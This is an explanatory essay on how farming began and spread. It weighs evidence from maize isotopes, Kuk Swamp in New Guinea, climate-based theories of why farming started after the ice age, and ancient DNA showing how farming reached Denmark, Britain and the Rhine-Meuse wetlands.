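Neff and colleagues used a newer method on 39 people from the same shelters and two later Maya towns. Bone collagen mixes carbon from everything a person eats, but some of the amino acids in it come directly from protein in food. The team measured five of these amino acids separately to estimate how much of people's protein came from maize, counting meat from animals that had eaten it. The average was 23 per cent for the 18 people who died between about 4150 and 1050 BC and 80 per cent for the 21 who died later. Fourteen of the 18 died before about 2350 BC, so the earlier average mostly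 describes the time before maize became a staple and does not show that people ate little maize until 1050 BC.

Their most surprising claim is that people were regularly eating maize-fed animals by 4150 BC, almost 4,000 years before the first direct evidence of domesticated animals in the region. They infer this from lysine, an amino acid that is scarce in maize. They calculate that even the person with the smallest share of lysine from maize, 14 per cent, would have had to eat about 850 g of dry maize a day to get it directly. They consider this impossible alongside the rest of the diet, and conclude that the lysine came through meat.

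The calculation depends on lysine making up only 0.15 per cent of maize protein. Standard food tables put it at 2 to 3 per cent, and at that level less than 200 g of maize a day would have been enough. The team also tested nobody who died before 4150 BC, although the shelters contain much older burials, so it is hard to know what share the model would give for someone who had never eaten maize. The earliest people may have eaten a little maize that the older method missed, but the case that maize was fed to animals is weak.

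### Seeds and nuts in eastern North America

Long before maize became important in eastern North America, people in the river valleys west of the Appalachians domesticated a local squash, sunflower, marshelder (a relative of sunflower with oily seeds) and goosefoot (a relative of quinoa). Domestication made sunflower and marshelder seeds larger and gave goosefoot a thinner seed coat. The seed crops were domesticated by about 2500 to 2000 BC, which makes the region an independent origin of farming, but their remains did not outweigh those of wild nuts until some 2,000 years later.

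Hickory nuts and acorns were strong competition for crops such as goosefoot. Trees produced them in huge quantities in a good autumn, they stored well, and people didn't have to clear ground or save seed. Goosefoot seeds are about a millimetre across and take a lot of work to harvest and clean. A small crop could still be worth growing as insurance, since nut trees bear heavily in some years and hardly at all in others.

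The comparison between seeds and nuts probably exaggerates the delay. People burned nutshell as fuel, so much of it survives as charcoal. They charred seeds, which they meant to eat, only by accident. Seeds could therefore have been an important food well before they outweighed shell in the hearths. It is harder to argue that seeds were the main food from the start, because the balance did eventually shift toward seeds, and a change in burning habits alone would then have to explain that shift.

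Maize came to dominate diets about a thousand years after the native seeds overtook nuts. The shift in human bones after AD 900 looks abrupt partly because carbon isotopes cannot distinguish the crops people already grew from nuts. Sunflower, marshelder and goosefoot have carbon ratios like those of hickory and oak. A family that switched from growing goosefoot to growing maize would therefore show the same jump as a family that had never farmed before taking up maize. The bones show how quickly people adopted maize, but agriculture as a whole developed more gradually.

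### Crops before ditches in northern Peru

Starch in the tartar on human teeth shows that people in the Ñanchoc Valley, on the western slopes of the Andes in northern Peru, ate squash, beans, peanuts and the sweet pods of a tree called pacay by about 6000 BC. They dug irrigation ditches roughly 2,000 years later. Ditches take shared labour to dig and have to be cleaned every year, so crops were probably important to people there by then.

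Irrigation ditches are evidence that people depended on crops, but a lack of ditches is not evidence against it, because rain-fed crops need none. Floods and later farmers also destroy old channels, so the oldest surviving ditch gives only a minimum age for irrigation. The teeth do not show clearly how much people depended on crops before then.

In the Supe Valley, further south on the Peruvian coast, people ate maize for many centuries without relying on it as a staple. *Analysis of starch grains trapped in human dental calculus in Áspero, Peru* reports maize starch in all the samples, from burials as early as 3000 to 2700 BC, but starch reveals little about how much maize people ate. Earlier isotope work had indicated that maize supplied less than 12 per cent of calories in the valley. Maize often turns up in ritual settings at Caral, a large early centre in the same valley, and elsewhere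 in the region people may have eaten it only at ceremonies or in season.

### Low-level food production

Bruce Smith used the term "low-level food production" for economies in which people manage wild plants, or grow domesticated crops but get well under half their calories from them. He regarded such economies as stable ways of life.

The American gaps are long enough to take this seriously, although they do not all measure the same thing:

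| Place | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Mexico and Belize | Domesticated maize, about 6700 BC | Maize over 70% of diet, about 2050 BC | 4,650 |
| Tehuacán Valley | First maize, about 3450 BC | Settled farming, about 1300 BC | 2,150 |
| Belize | First clear maize in diets, about 2750 BC | Maize over 70% of diet, about 2050 BC | 700 |
| Ñanchoc Valley | Several crops, about 6000 BC | Irrigation ditches, about 4000 BC | 2,000 |
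| Eastern North America | Domesticated seed crops, 2500 to 2000 BC | Seeds outweigh nuts | 2,000 |

How long these economies lasted is not enough to tell whether they were stable or slowly shifting to farming. If they were shifting, the share of food from crops should have risen fairly steadily. If they were stable, that share should have stayed low for a long time and then changed when something disturbed them, and it should sometimes have fallen.

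The Belize skeletons fit the second pattern better, with little or no detectable maize for thousands of years and then a rise within 700 years. The Tehuacán dogs fit the first, but there are few of them. Eastern North America shows both patterns. Native seeds overtook nuts without any major new crop, which suggests that the economy was changing slowly on its own. Maize then became dominant within about two centuries.

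Later farmers also did not always increase their reliance on maize. Early in their history, people of the Casarabe culture in the Bolivian Amazon ate as much maize as Classic Maya farmers, but they ate less from about AD 800. *Stable isotope evidence for pre-colonial maize agriculture and animal management in the Bolivian Amazon* suggests that they either grew a wider range of food or traded for more of it. In central Brazil, the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology reports, people in large villages lived on maize grown with other crops, while their neighbours continued to produce food in more varied ways. Both cases show that having productive maize did not force people to depend on it, but they are limited support for Smith because neither shows farmers returning to foraging.

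Smith's view is harder to reconcile with how the maize plant itself changed. Cobs went from two or four rows of kernels to eight and then to 10 or more, while people's diets apparently changed little. An economy could therefore seem stable to the people living in it while its crops slowly improved until they could support a different economy in its place.

This would also explain how a slow improvement in maize could end in a fairly quick change of diet. Suppose the food people got from an hour's work on maize doubled every 1,000 years, starting at an eighth of what they got from their least rewarding wild food. Maize would take 3,000 years to match that food, and until then people would have little reason to plant more than a small reserve. If their most rewarding wild food yielded 1.6 times as much per hour as the least rewarding, maize would surpass them all within another 700 years. The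 numbers are only illustrative, and real people also cared about risk, taste and ceremony. But in this example, steady improvement in maize is enough to produce a long wait and then a short transition, without a drought or an invention.

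## New Guinea and the number and timing of independent origins

Wheat, rice, millet and maize grow from seed, and archaeologists date their domestication from changes in the ear or cob. In highland New Guinea, people farmed bananas, taro and yams, which gardeners grow from suckers, cuttings and pieces of tuber. The best evidence of early farming there comes from the remains of gardens at Kuk Swamp, in the upper Wahgi Valley of Papua New Guinea.

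The archaeologist Jack Golson began work at Kuk in the 1970s, where modern plantation drains cut through much older ditches and hollows. Archaeologists have since dug more than 200 trenches there. *Origins of agriculture at Kuk Swamp in the Highlands of New Guinea* (Denham, Haberle and colleagues, 2003) dated three phases of use. People were exploiting plants on the edge of the swamp between 8270 and 7960 BC, building planting mounds by 5000 to 4490 BC, and digging drainage ditches by 2400 to 2030 BC.

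### Plots, mounds and ditches at Kuk

The oldest surface has pits, shallow runnels and stakeholes beside a former channel. A stone flake found there has taro starch on its edge, and someone used a pestle from the channel bed to prepare a yam. These finds show that people ate the plants but don't establish whether they planted them.

Golson and his colleague Philip Hughes think people dug the channel to drain the plot, which would make this one of the oldest farming sites in the world. They point out that the channel seems to run straight through a low hillock, whereas a natural stream would have gone round. Tim Denham, who re-excavated the site in the late 1990s, replies that swamp soils shrink unevenly as they dry, so the hillock may not have existed ten thousand years ago. *Early Agriculture in the Highlands of New Guinea* (Denham 2004) concluded that the evidence was too weak to call the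 channel artificial, and noted that Golson had doubts at first. In *Phase 1*, a chapter they wrote together, Denham, Golson and Hughes agree only that people were using plants at the swamp's edge, perhaps in short-lived plots like those they were clearing by fire on the slopes above.

Denham's caution seems right, because pits and stakeholes are easy to misread. The excavators once thought a similar pair from the mound phase marked where someone had tethered a pig, but they dropped the idea because pigs probably reached New Guinea only within the last 3,000 years.

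The mounds are much better evidence. Golson, Denham and colleagues (2017), in *Ten Thousand Years of Cultivation at Kuk Swamp*, describe regular networks of hollows with "islands" of clay between them. Gardeners heaped soil from the hollows onto the islands to form mounds, of which only the bases survive. Some clays form similar patterns naturally as they swell and shrink, but the soil chemistry and wetness of the site rule that out here. Banana phytoliths are unusually common in some of the hollows, and microscopic algae show that the ground was damp but not permanently flooded. At about the same time, forest pollen fell sharply and grassland that people maintained by burning spread across the valley floor.

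Denham and Golson's teams call this agriculture. It is certainly intensive cultivation, but the evidence from Kuk doesn't show how much of their food people grew, so we can't tell whether it was agriculture in the sense of supplying most of the diet. The extent of the grassland suggests that gardens mattered a good deal.

By the third phase, people were digging straight ditches that fed into larger ones, which led to a main channel. One set of ditches enclosed a plot of 29 by 24 metres. At Tambul, a colder site at 2,240 metres, someone left a wooden spade in a ditch between about 2550 and 2050 BC.

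The mounds appeared about 3,000 years after the first plots, and the ditches about 2,500 years after the mounds. Archaeologists have found no gardens at Kuk from the first interval, although charcoal and eroded soil show that people kept clearing the surrounding land. Erosion and later gardening have probably destroyed the early gardens on the slopes. The swamp therefore preserves evidence of occasional use of wet ground, and farming on dry land could have developed more smoothly than the three phases suggest.

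The mounds are also old enough to establish New Guinea as an independent origin of agriculture. Austronesian-speaking seafarers, who spread farming through much of the Pacific, reached the region too late to have introduced farming there. *Earliest Pottery on New Guinea Mainland Reveals Austronesian Influences in Highland Environments* dates pottery in the highlands to about 1000 BC, some 3,500 years after the first mounds.

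People were still gardening at Kuk in the 1990s, but seven thousand years of farming in the highlands had produced no cities or states. Southwest Asia went from farming to cities in less time, so lack of time can't be the explanation. One possible reason is that taro and bananas keep poorly once harvested, which makes them harder than grain for a ruler to tax and store. Farming alone was not enough to produce the kind of society that Childe described as its sequel.

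### Why there is no moment of domestication

As *Commensal domestication pathways amongst plants* points out, the loss of shattering and changes in seed size or dormancy do not help identify domestication in crops that people grow from cuttings. Some of these crops have almost stopped producing seeds, and many cultivated bananas have only vestigial ones.

A cutting is a genetic copy of its parent, so a gardener who likes one plant can start multiplying it at once. If a banana plant gave five usable suckers a year, and so did each of its offspring, one plant could become more than 3,000 in five years. A selection coefficient of 0.003 would not describe how quickly a chosen plant spreads in such a garden. *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) revives the geographer Carl Sauer's argument that people who handled plants one at a time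 could have chosen useful traits deliberately and fixed them faster than cereal growers did. Its example is a squash, grown from seed but harvested individually, that lost its bitterness within about 800 years of the first evidence for its domestication.

Rapid cloning does not give a clear domestication date for the crop as a whole, because gardeners in the next valley could favour a different plant and anyone could add wild seedlings at any time. *Artificial selection optimizes clonality in chaya (Cnidoscolus aconitifolius)* reports that people domesticated many clonally propagated crops in the wet tropics, where some still grow beside their wild ancestors. In New Guinea, archaeologists can therefore date the gardens but not the domestication of the plants grown in them.

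### Counting the origins

The list of independent origins has grown since New Guinea was added. When the Kuk dates appeared in 2003, the news report *An Early Heartland of Agriculture Is Found in New Guinea* presented New Guinea as an addition to five accepted regions. In 2014, Larson and colleagues counted at least 11 regions and noted that researchers had suggested several more. In *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), the economist Andrea Matranga uses a different list, which the biologist Michael Purugganan and the archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller compiled in 2009. According to Matranga, it has 7 generally accepted primary centres and 17 possible secondary ones.

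The totals differ mainly because people can domesticate a local plant after learning about farming from someone else. In Africa and India, for example, people had domesticated animals before they domesticated local crops. A count of all the places where people domesticated something includes many such regions, some of which would be left out if the count covered only places where people started farming without an example to follow. Larson and colleagues acknowledge that these two kinds of places are hard to tell apart. Totals also depend on whether northern and southern China count as one origin or two.

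*Unravelling domestication* identifies the Ethiopian highlands as the source of t'ef (a small-grained cereal), finger millet, coffee and enset (a relative of the banana). But few ancient plant remains survive there, and wild and feral forms of the crops are still common, so researchers struggle to reconstruct how the crops were domesticated.

Larson and colleagues single out two periods as the most important, about 10,050 to 7050 BC and 5050 to 2050 BC. The main regions, with later finds added, are:

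| Region | Early evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia | Non-shattering barley | Early ninth millennium BC |
| North-western South America | Domesticated squash | About 8050 BC |
| Southern Mexico | Domesticated squash | By 8000 BC |
| Lower Yangtze | Heritable change in rice | By 6450 BC, perhaps before 7050 BC |
| Northern China | Domesticated millet | By 6050 to 5550 BC, perhaps by 7800 BC |
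| Highland New Guinea | Planting mounds | 5000 to 4490 BC |
| Parts of Africa and India | Local crops | Probably after 5000 BC |
| Eastern North America | Domesticated seed crops | 2500 to 2000 BC |

The firmer dates for both Chinese regions fall between the two periods, so the gap may not be real. The dates are also not strictly comparable, because the one for New Guinea marks the appearance of gardens, while most of the others mark a change in a plant. If the plots of about 8000 BC at Kuk were gardens, New Guinea would belong to the earliest group.

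### A worldwide break after the ice age

Farming looks much more sudden when these origins are considered together than when each is considered alone. People lived entirely by hunting and gathering for more than 95 per cent of our species' history. Then, within some 7,000 years, people on several continents who had no known contact with one another began to farm.

Chance is a poor explanation for why the independent origins of agriculture all came after the ice age. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, estimate that people with essentially modern abilities had about 30,000 years before the end of the ice age in which they could have started farming. About 11,600 years have passed since. If seven origins had fallen at random across those 41,600 years, the probability of all seven coming after the ice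 age would be (11,600/41,600)⁷, or about 1 in 7,600. For eleven origins, it would be about 1 in 1.3 million.

The calculation rules out a constant chance of inventing farming, but the chance could have risen without an outside cause if populations or knowledge of plants had been growing. Richerson and colleagues doubt both explanations. Even at 0.1 per cent growth a year, a population would double more than 40 times in 30,000 years, so crowding should have forced people into farming much earlier. People also had the basic tools for gathering and processing plants at least ten thousand years before the ice age ended. A change that occurred everywhere at about the right time would fit better, and climate is the obvious candidate.

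### Stable weather and more carbon dioxide

Richerson and colleagues propose that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory after it. Their main evidence for the first claim is Greenland ice, in which oxygen isotopes record temperature and dust records dryness. Both swung sharply during the ice age, sometimes within a decade or two, and then stabilized. Sediments off California show a similar pattern, with sea temperatures varying by about 8°C during the ice age and about 2°C since.

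Modern farmers already lose about a tenth of their crops to weather. Richerson and colleagues suggest that during the last ice age, droughts and floods that now come once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could switch to whichever plant was doing well, but people who depended on one or two crops could not. Carbon dioxide was also scarcer, at about 190 parts per million compared with 250 at the start of the present warm period, so plants grew more slowly.

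The second claim depends on competition. Farmers get more food from the same land, so they become more numerous and displace or absorb their neighbours. Once farming is possible anywhere, it should eventually take over wherever crops will grow.

A cold spell from about 10,950 to 9,650 BC offers a partial test. The Natufians had settled down and begun using wild cereals heavily in the warm centuries before it, and Richerson and colleagues think they became more mobile again when the climate turned cold and erratic. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout, which suggests that climate instability mattered independently of carbon dioxide. Other archaeologists think the cold spell pushed the Natufians into their first experiments with planting, but Richerson and colleagues reply that about 15 similar cold spells earlier in the ice age had not led anyone to farm.

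Earlier warm periods are a harder problem. The last one began about 130,000 years ago, and carbon dioxide levels were higher then than at the start of the present warm period. Richerson and colleagues think people were not yet capable of developing agriculture, and add that the climate may have been less stable. If they are right about people's abilities, a good climate was necessary for farming but not sufficient.

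### Harsher seasons and the need to store food

Matranga objects that a general improvement in climate doesn't explain why people near the equator, where it had long been warm, didn't start farming earlier. He thinks greater differences between seasons triggered the change. By about 10,000 BC, slow changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt had made seasonal swings in sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years. People responded by storing food for the lean season, which kept them near their stores. Living in one place with a stock of seed made farming easier to invent.

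In his model, a band can spend the summer on a hill that yields 1 + *σ* units of food and the winter in a valley that yields 1 − *σ* + *γ*. Here *σ* measures how seasonal the climate is and *γ* how much moving helps. If the band stays on the hill all year, it gets 1 + *σ* in summer and only 1 − *σ* in winter, but it can store the surplus and eat 1 unit in each season. People in the model dislike hunger more than they enjoy plenty (their wellbeing is the sum of the logarithms of what they eat), so they settle if

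(1 + *σ*)(1 − *σ* + *γ*) < 1.

If *γ* is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.2, the left side is 1.08 and the band keeps moving. If *σ* rises to 0.4, the left side falls to 0.98 and the band settles, even though it then eats 2 units a year instead of 2.1. The model therefore also gives a reason why people accepted a poorer diet. Early farmers were often shorter than their foraging ancestors, but their bones usually have fewer of the lines that form when a child starves and then recovers. In the central Ohio Valley, the average fell from 11 lines to 4 as people took up farming and became about 3 cm shorter.

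Matranga tested the idea with a computer reconstruction of past climates. With his preferred controls, places where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C wider took up farming about 1,500 years earlier (his introduction also gives 1,000). Most of these places adopted farming from others, and the dates generally apply to whole modern countries, so this is mainly evidence about adoption. He has only seven cases of invention. He also checked whether harsher seasons, settled life and storage came before farming in each of those seven regions, and found support for 22 of 28 predictions. In Mexico, some cultivation came before both settled life and intensive storage, the reverse of the order the theory requires.

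New Guinea is not among the seven and would be hard to add. Kuk is close to the equator, where temperatures vary little through the year, and bananas and taro store poorly. Matranga's theory applies at most to seasonal regions where people could live on stored grain, nuts or seeds, although Levine calls it "The Answer" in *Can we solve the industrial revolution?*.

### Late starters and places that never began

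Whatever changed at the end of the ice age did not set off farming promptly. Non-shattering barley appeared in Southwest Asia within about a thousand years, but the first mounds at Kuk came nearly 5,000 years after the ice age, and the seed crops of eastern North America came more than 7,000 years after it. Larson and colleagues note that people domesticated most of the species on their list in the later of the two main periods. A spread of 7,000 years is more than half the time since the ice age, though it is short compared with the history of our species.

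Some people in suitable climates never started farming. Much of western North America resembles the Near East ecologically, yet people there lived by hunting, fishing and gathering until Europeans arrived, as did people in Australia. Matranga can explain Australia, because the increase in seasonality largely missed the southern temperate zone, but California is harder to explain because it has long dry summers and its people stored acorns. Richerson and colleagues say that new ways of getting food evolve slowly and that some regions had not had enough time. That is possible, but a theory in which farming is compulsory "in the long run" is hard to test if every place without farming can be said to have needed more time.

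The better-supported conclusion is that the end of the ice age removed an obstacle to farming. This explains why nobody seems to have established farming before then. Local plants, neighbours and the quality of wild food probably had more influence on whether and when people started.

### One trigger and many origins

If the origins of farming shared a trigger, they provide less evidence about timing than their number suggests. Eleven regions would give eleven separate observations of how long human societies take to start farming only if people in each region had started for unrelated reasons. If the climate prevented farming in all of them until 9650 BC, the long wait before that date counts as one observation. When *n* observations each have a correlation of *ρ* with every other, their average is only as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The real correlation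 is unknown, but even a moderate one of 0.5 would make eleven origins equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

People in Mexico, China and New Guinea could not have copied one another, so the delays after the ice age are more nearly independent, as are the times they then took to domesticate their crops and to depend on them. These durations vary widely, and none of the well-dated ones is short compared with a human lifetime.

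## The spread of farming into Europe

Most regions got farming from elsewhere, either because local people adopted crops and animals that others had already domesticated or because newcomers who had them took over the land. Europe is the best-studied case. Its first farmers brought wheat, barley, sheep and goats from Southwest Asia, so they did not have to wait for wild cereals to evolve ears that don't shatter. Farming still took about 3,000 years to spread from Greece to Britain, but in many places along the way it took over within a few generations.

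### About a kilometre a year

The archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza made the first estimate of how fast farming spread across Europe in 1971. They took radiocarbon dates from 53 early farming sites in Europe, measured each site's distance from a possible starting point such as Jericho, and fitted a straight line to distance and age. The slope gave a speed of about 1 km a year. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) repeated the analysis with 735 sites in Europe and the Near East and found a speed of between 0.6 and 1.3 km a year.

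Much of that range comes from how the line is fitted. With one of their starting points, predicting distance from date gives 0.71 km a year, while predicting date from distance gives 1.04. The two would agree if every site lay exactly on the line. Their ratio is the square of the correlation coefficient, here about 0.68, so distance accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in the dates. The other third includes dating errors and places where farming arrived earlier or later than their distance would predict.

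Athens is about 2,400 km from London in a straight line. Farming would take 2,400 years to spread that far at 1 km a year, 4,000 years at 0.6 km a year and 1,850 years at 1.3 km a year, the two ends of the range. Farmers had settled in Crete and southern Greece by about 7000 BC. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019), in *Ancient genomes indicate population replacement in Early Neolithic Britain*, date the arrival of farmers in Britain to between 3975 and 3722 BC. Using the midpoint of those dates, the spread took some 3,150 years, at 0.76 km a year. The rate is 0.9 km a year if measured from the middle of the seventh millennium BC, where Salavert (2017) places the emergence of agriculture in Europe.

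Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza explained the steady average with a model from population biology, the wave of advance. Farming families have many children where land is free, the children settle a short way off when they grow up, and the edge of the farmed area creeps outwards without anyone setting out to colonise a continent. A later version of the model allows for the years that children spend at home. It gives the speed as

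*v* = √(*am*/*T*) / (1 + *aT*/2),

where *a* is the growth rate of the population at the edge, *m* is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and *T* is the length of a generation. If the population grows by 3.2 per cent a year, people typically move a little under 40 km (*m* = 1,500 km²) and a generation lasts 32 years, the edge advances by 0.81 km a year. Using a range of values from anthropological records, Pinhasi and colleagues get 0.6 to 1.1 km a year, which overlaps with most of the observed range.

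The model also shows why farming could spread slowly across the continent but fill a single valley quickly. A population growing by 3.2 per cent a year doubles every 22 years. Such growth could not have lasted 3,000 years, which would mean more than 130 doublings, but it only had to last until the local land filled up. If growth tails off in the usual S-shaped way, the farmers go from 1 to 99 per cent of the number the land can support in about 290 years, or sooner if newcomers keep arriving.

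Pinhasi and colleagues took the match between the predicted and observed speeds as support for migration, and noted that nobody had derived the same speed from a model in which only the idea of farming spread. They also argued that ideas should spread faster than farming did, as pottery later did. Neither argument is strong, because a rival model could still have been possible even though none existed in 2005, and foragers can learn to make pots without reorganising their whole year, as farming would require. Ancient DNA has since provided much better evidence that farmers migrated.

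### Leaps and halts

*Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* describes an advance that was regular only at the scale of the whole continent. *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition across different regions* maps the arrival of farming at 918 sites in 250-year steps. The steps are closer together on the map in the Alps and northern Europe, where farming spread more slowly.

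In other places farming spread several times faster than the average. The first farmers of central Europe, known as the LBK after the German name for their line-decorated pottery, probably took only two or three centuries to spread from western Hungary to the Rhine. They settled on loess, a fertile wind-blown soil, and skipped much of the land in between. In the western Mediterranean, the earliest dates suggest that farming spread about 2,500 km in roughly 300 years, most likely carried by people travelling along the coast by boat.

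The table compares these advances with three of the halts, using approximate straight-line distances.

| Stretch | Distance | Time | Rate (km a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus to Crete | 600 km | Almost 1,000 years | 0.6 |
| Western Mediterranean coast | 2,500 km | About 300 years | 8 |
| Western Hungary to the Rhine | 1,000 km | 200 to 300 years | 3 to 5 |
| German loess to Denmark | 350 km | Over 1,000 years | Under 0.4 |
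| Across the Channel to Britain | 35 km at the narrowest | About 1,000 years | Under 0.1 |

Farmers had shipped crops and animals to Cyprus by about 8200 BC. Pinhasi and colleagues find it puzzling that farming then took so long to reach Crete, because people in the region regularly used boats, which also brought obsidian, a volcanic glass, from Anatolia to the same early sites on Cyprus. The delay has little effect on the average rate of spread, since 600 km in 1,000 years is within the range for steady spread. A line fitted to the dates therefore cannot show whether farmers advanced gradually or stayed put for a thousand years and then sailed.

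The halt before the Channel matters more for the journey to Britain. If it lasted 1,000 of the 3,150 years, farming covered the 2,400 km in the other 2,150 years, at 1.1 km a year. The real speed was probably higher, because DNA links most early British farmers to populations that had spread along the Mediterranean. A route from Athens to London through Barcelona is about 3,000 km, which would make the speed 1.4 km a year.

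Farming did not begin in southern Scandinavia until about 3950 BC. Before then, foragers of the Ertebølle culture lived there, mostly along the coast and often in large settlements that they seem to have occupied all year. Axes of foreign type suggest that they traded with farming communities south of the Baltic. Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024), in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*, call the delay a mystery. They suggest that rich fishing supported too many foragers for farmers to move in easily, and that the Ertebølle people may have had enough experience of fighting to defend their territory.

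Both suggestions explain farming's long absence better than its eventual arrival. A change in climate could explain when it arrived. *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* links the spread of farming through Scandinavia to a rapid warming around 4050 BC that lengthened the growing season, but Allentoft and colleagues note that other studies have not confirmed this explanation. The oldest of the 70 Scandinavian cereal sites, at Oxie in southern Sweden, dates to about 4200 BC, slightly before the warming, though neither date is precise enough to show which came first.

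### New people in Denmark and Britain

Europe's first farmers descended mainly from people who lived around the Aegean and in western Anatolia. Because these farmers differed genetically from European foragers, geneticists can estimate how much of an ancient person's ancestry came from each group.

Allentoft and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 100 people who lived in Denmark over a span of about 7,300 years. The 38 foragers belonged to a single population that had changed little genetically since about 8550 BC, although its tools had changed several times. Around 3950 BC, people with farmer ancestry appeared. The earliest is a woman from a bog at Viksø, who died between 3946 and 3768 BC.

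These farmers had between 10 and 35 per cent forager ancestry, but most of it came from foragers their ancestors had mixed with elsewhere, before farming reached Denmark. Ancestry from local foragers appears in only some of the farmers, usually makes up less than about 10 per cent, and is more common after about 3450 BC.

Diets changed at the same time. Carbon and nitrogen isotopes in the bones of late foragers show that they got most of their protein from the sea, whereas the farmers got theirs mainly from crops and livestock. Pollen from a lake on the island of Zealand shows farmers beginning to clear the old forest, although open grassland became widespread only from about 3700 BC.

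Allentoft and colleagues describe the transition as very abrupt, and it was compared with the changes in the domestication record. But the radiocarbon date of a single skeleton typically has a range of about two centuries, so the change in any one district could have taken one generation or several.

The British evidence supports the same conclusion. Brace and colleagues analysed 6 foragers and 67 Neolithic people, and found that about 74 per cent of the farmers' ancestry on average came from the Aegean. The rest was forager ancestry, most of which was already present in the early farmers of Iberia, whom the British farmers closely resemble. The British farmers had only about 10 percentage points more, and even that could have come from foragers on the Continent rather than in Britain.

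The team found signs of recent mixing only in western Scotland, where two people from Raschoille Cave had a forager ancestor roughly four generations back, give or take about three. After farmer ancestry appeared in Britain, it took between 59 and 386 years to reach central England, the last region in the sample. Six genomes are a small sample of the whole island's foragers, but all six fit the same pattern, and the farmers differ from them so much that a larger sample is unlikely to reverse the result.

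### What replacement meant for the foragers

"Population replacement" describes the ancestry of later people and does not necessarily mean that the earlier ones were killed. If 500 farmers move into a district where 500 foragers live, and the farmers' numbers grow by 1 per cent a year while the foragers' stay the same, there will be about 9,900 farmers after 300 years. If the two groups then merge, their descendants will have about 5 per cent forager ancestry. Geneticists would find a 95 per cent replacement, even though the number of foragers had never fallen.

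The newcomers may have been few at first. Catling reports in *Invasion, colonisation, or imitation* that a large dating project published in 2011 concluded that a fairly small group of founders brought farming to Britain. Surveys in Greece and Italy have found very few sites from the last centuries before farming, so the land there may have been nearly empty when farmers arrived.

Growth alone is a less convincing explanation on the Danish coast, where foragers were probably numerous. If they had kept their numbers and later merged with the farmers, their ancestry should be easier to find. They probably declined in number or had few surviving children with the newcomers. Allentoft and colleagues say they do not know how the Ertebølle people disappeared. Farmers could have taken their best land, brought new diseases or attacked them, and the genomes are compatible with any of these.

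Some foragers took up farming. Dragsholm Man, who died on Zealand between 3997 and 3714 BC, had forager ancestry, but the isotopes in his bones indicate a farmer's diet, and his grave goods are of the farmers' type. He lies beside a forager mother and daughter who were not related to him. On the island of Lolland, someone with forager ancestry left DNA in a piece of birch pitch chewed between 3908 and 3711 BC. People of forager descent therefore lived on for decades, perhaps centuries, after the farmers came. The switch from fishing to farming may have taken place within the lifetime of someone like Dragsholm Man or his parents.

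About a thousand years after the farmers arrived, people whose ancestors came largely from the steppe north of the Black Sea replaced most of them in turn. This second turnover was about as complete as the first, but it made no obvious difference to the dietary isotopes in people's bones. A new population can therefore take over without bringing a new way of getting food, so genomes have to be read alongside evidence of diet.

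### Slow adoption in the Rhine and Meuse wetlands

Farming spread differently in the wetlands of the lower Rhine and Meuse, in what is now the Netherlands and neighbouring parts of Belgium and Germany. LBK farmers settled the loess just to the south around 5500 BC. The wetlands had rivers, peat bogs and dunes, with plenty of fish and game but little dry ground for fields.

Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, assembled genomes from 112 people who lived in the Lower Rhine-Meuse region between 8500 and 1700 BC. The first wetland people to grow crops varied widely in ancestry. At Nieuwegein, a mother and daughter had only forager ancestors, while a woman from the same site who died between 4342 and 4171 BC had 37 per cent farmer ancestry. For about 1,500 years after that, most people in the region had 40 to 50 per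 cent forager ancestry. Such high levels lasted about 3,000 years longer there than in most of Europe.

Farmer ancestry came mainly through women. All 43 Neolithic men with usable data had Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, of types found among European foragers. By contrast, 50 of 71 people had mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, of farmer types. Farmer ancestry was also more common on the X chromosome than in the rest of the genome. This is expected if it came through women, because women have two X chromosomes and men have one, so mothers supply two-thirds of the X chromosomes in the next generation.

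Olalde and colleagues infer that forager communities took in farmer women, who probably brought knowledge of farming with them. We cannot tell from genetic data whether these women married in or were captured, and some of the "forager" male lines could have joined farming populations earlier, on the way from Anatolia. But these figures would be very hard to reconcile with wholesale replacement, as in Denmark.

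The economy changed slowly too. About 1,200 years passed between the arrival of the LBK nearby and the first moves towards farming in the wetlands. For many centuries after that, people grew crops and kept animals but lived mostly by hunting, fishing and gathering, which is low-level food production in Smith's sense. Farming became more intensive only around 3000 BC, when they began using the ard, a simple plough. The whole process took about 2,500 years, close to the time between the first domesticated crops in eastern North America and people's dependence on them. After 2500 BC, however, newcomers who used Bell Beaker pottery largely replaced the local population, supplying 82 to 87 per cent of the region's ancestry.

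Farming arrived quickly with migrants in Denmark and slowly without them in the wetlands, but migration alone may not explain the difference, because the land differed too. The marshes suited LBK farming badly, which could have kept farmers out and also given the locals little reason to copy them. Dragsholm Man shows that a forager could switch to farming quickly where the land allowed it.

A second region of continuity is the lower Dnipro valley in Ukraine. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow*, which analysed 56 people from central and eastern Europe, found that the valley's population stayed genetically much the same for 4,000 years, up to the end of the Neolithic. Archaeologists in eastern Europe often use "Neolithic" for the arrival of pottery, and many of these communities went on living mainly by fishing and hunting, so the finding is weaker evidence about farming than the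 word "Neolithic" suggests.

### When British farmers gave up cereals

Farming could also decline after it had arrived. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that people in Britain began growing cereals in about 4000 BC but largely stopped, and lived mainly from livestock between 3300 and 1500 BC. In their account, crop growing revived strongly only in the Middle Bronze Age. They connect the decline to a fall in population, which they think a worsening climate triggered. People built Stonehenge and other great stone monuments during the same period.

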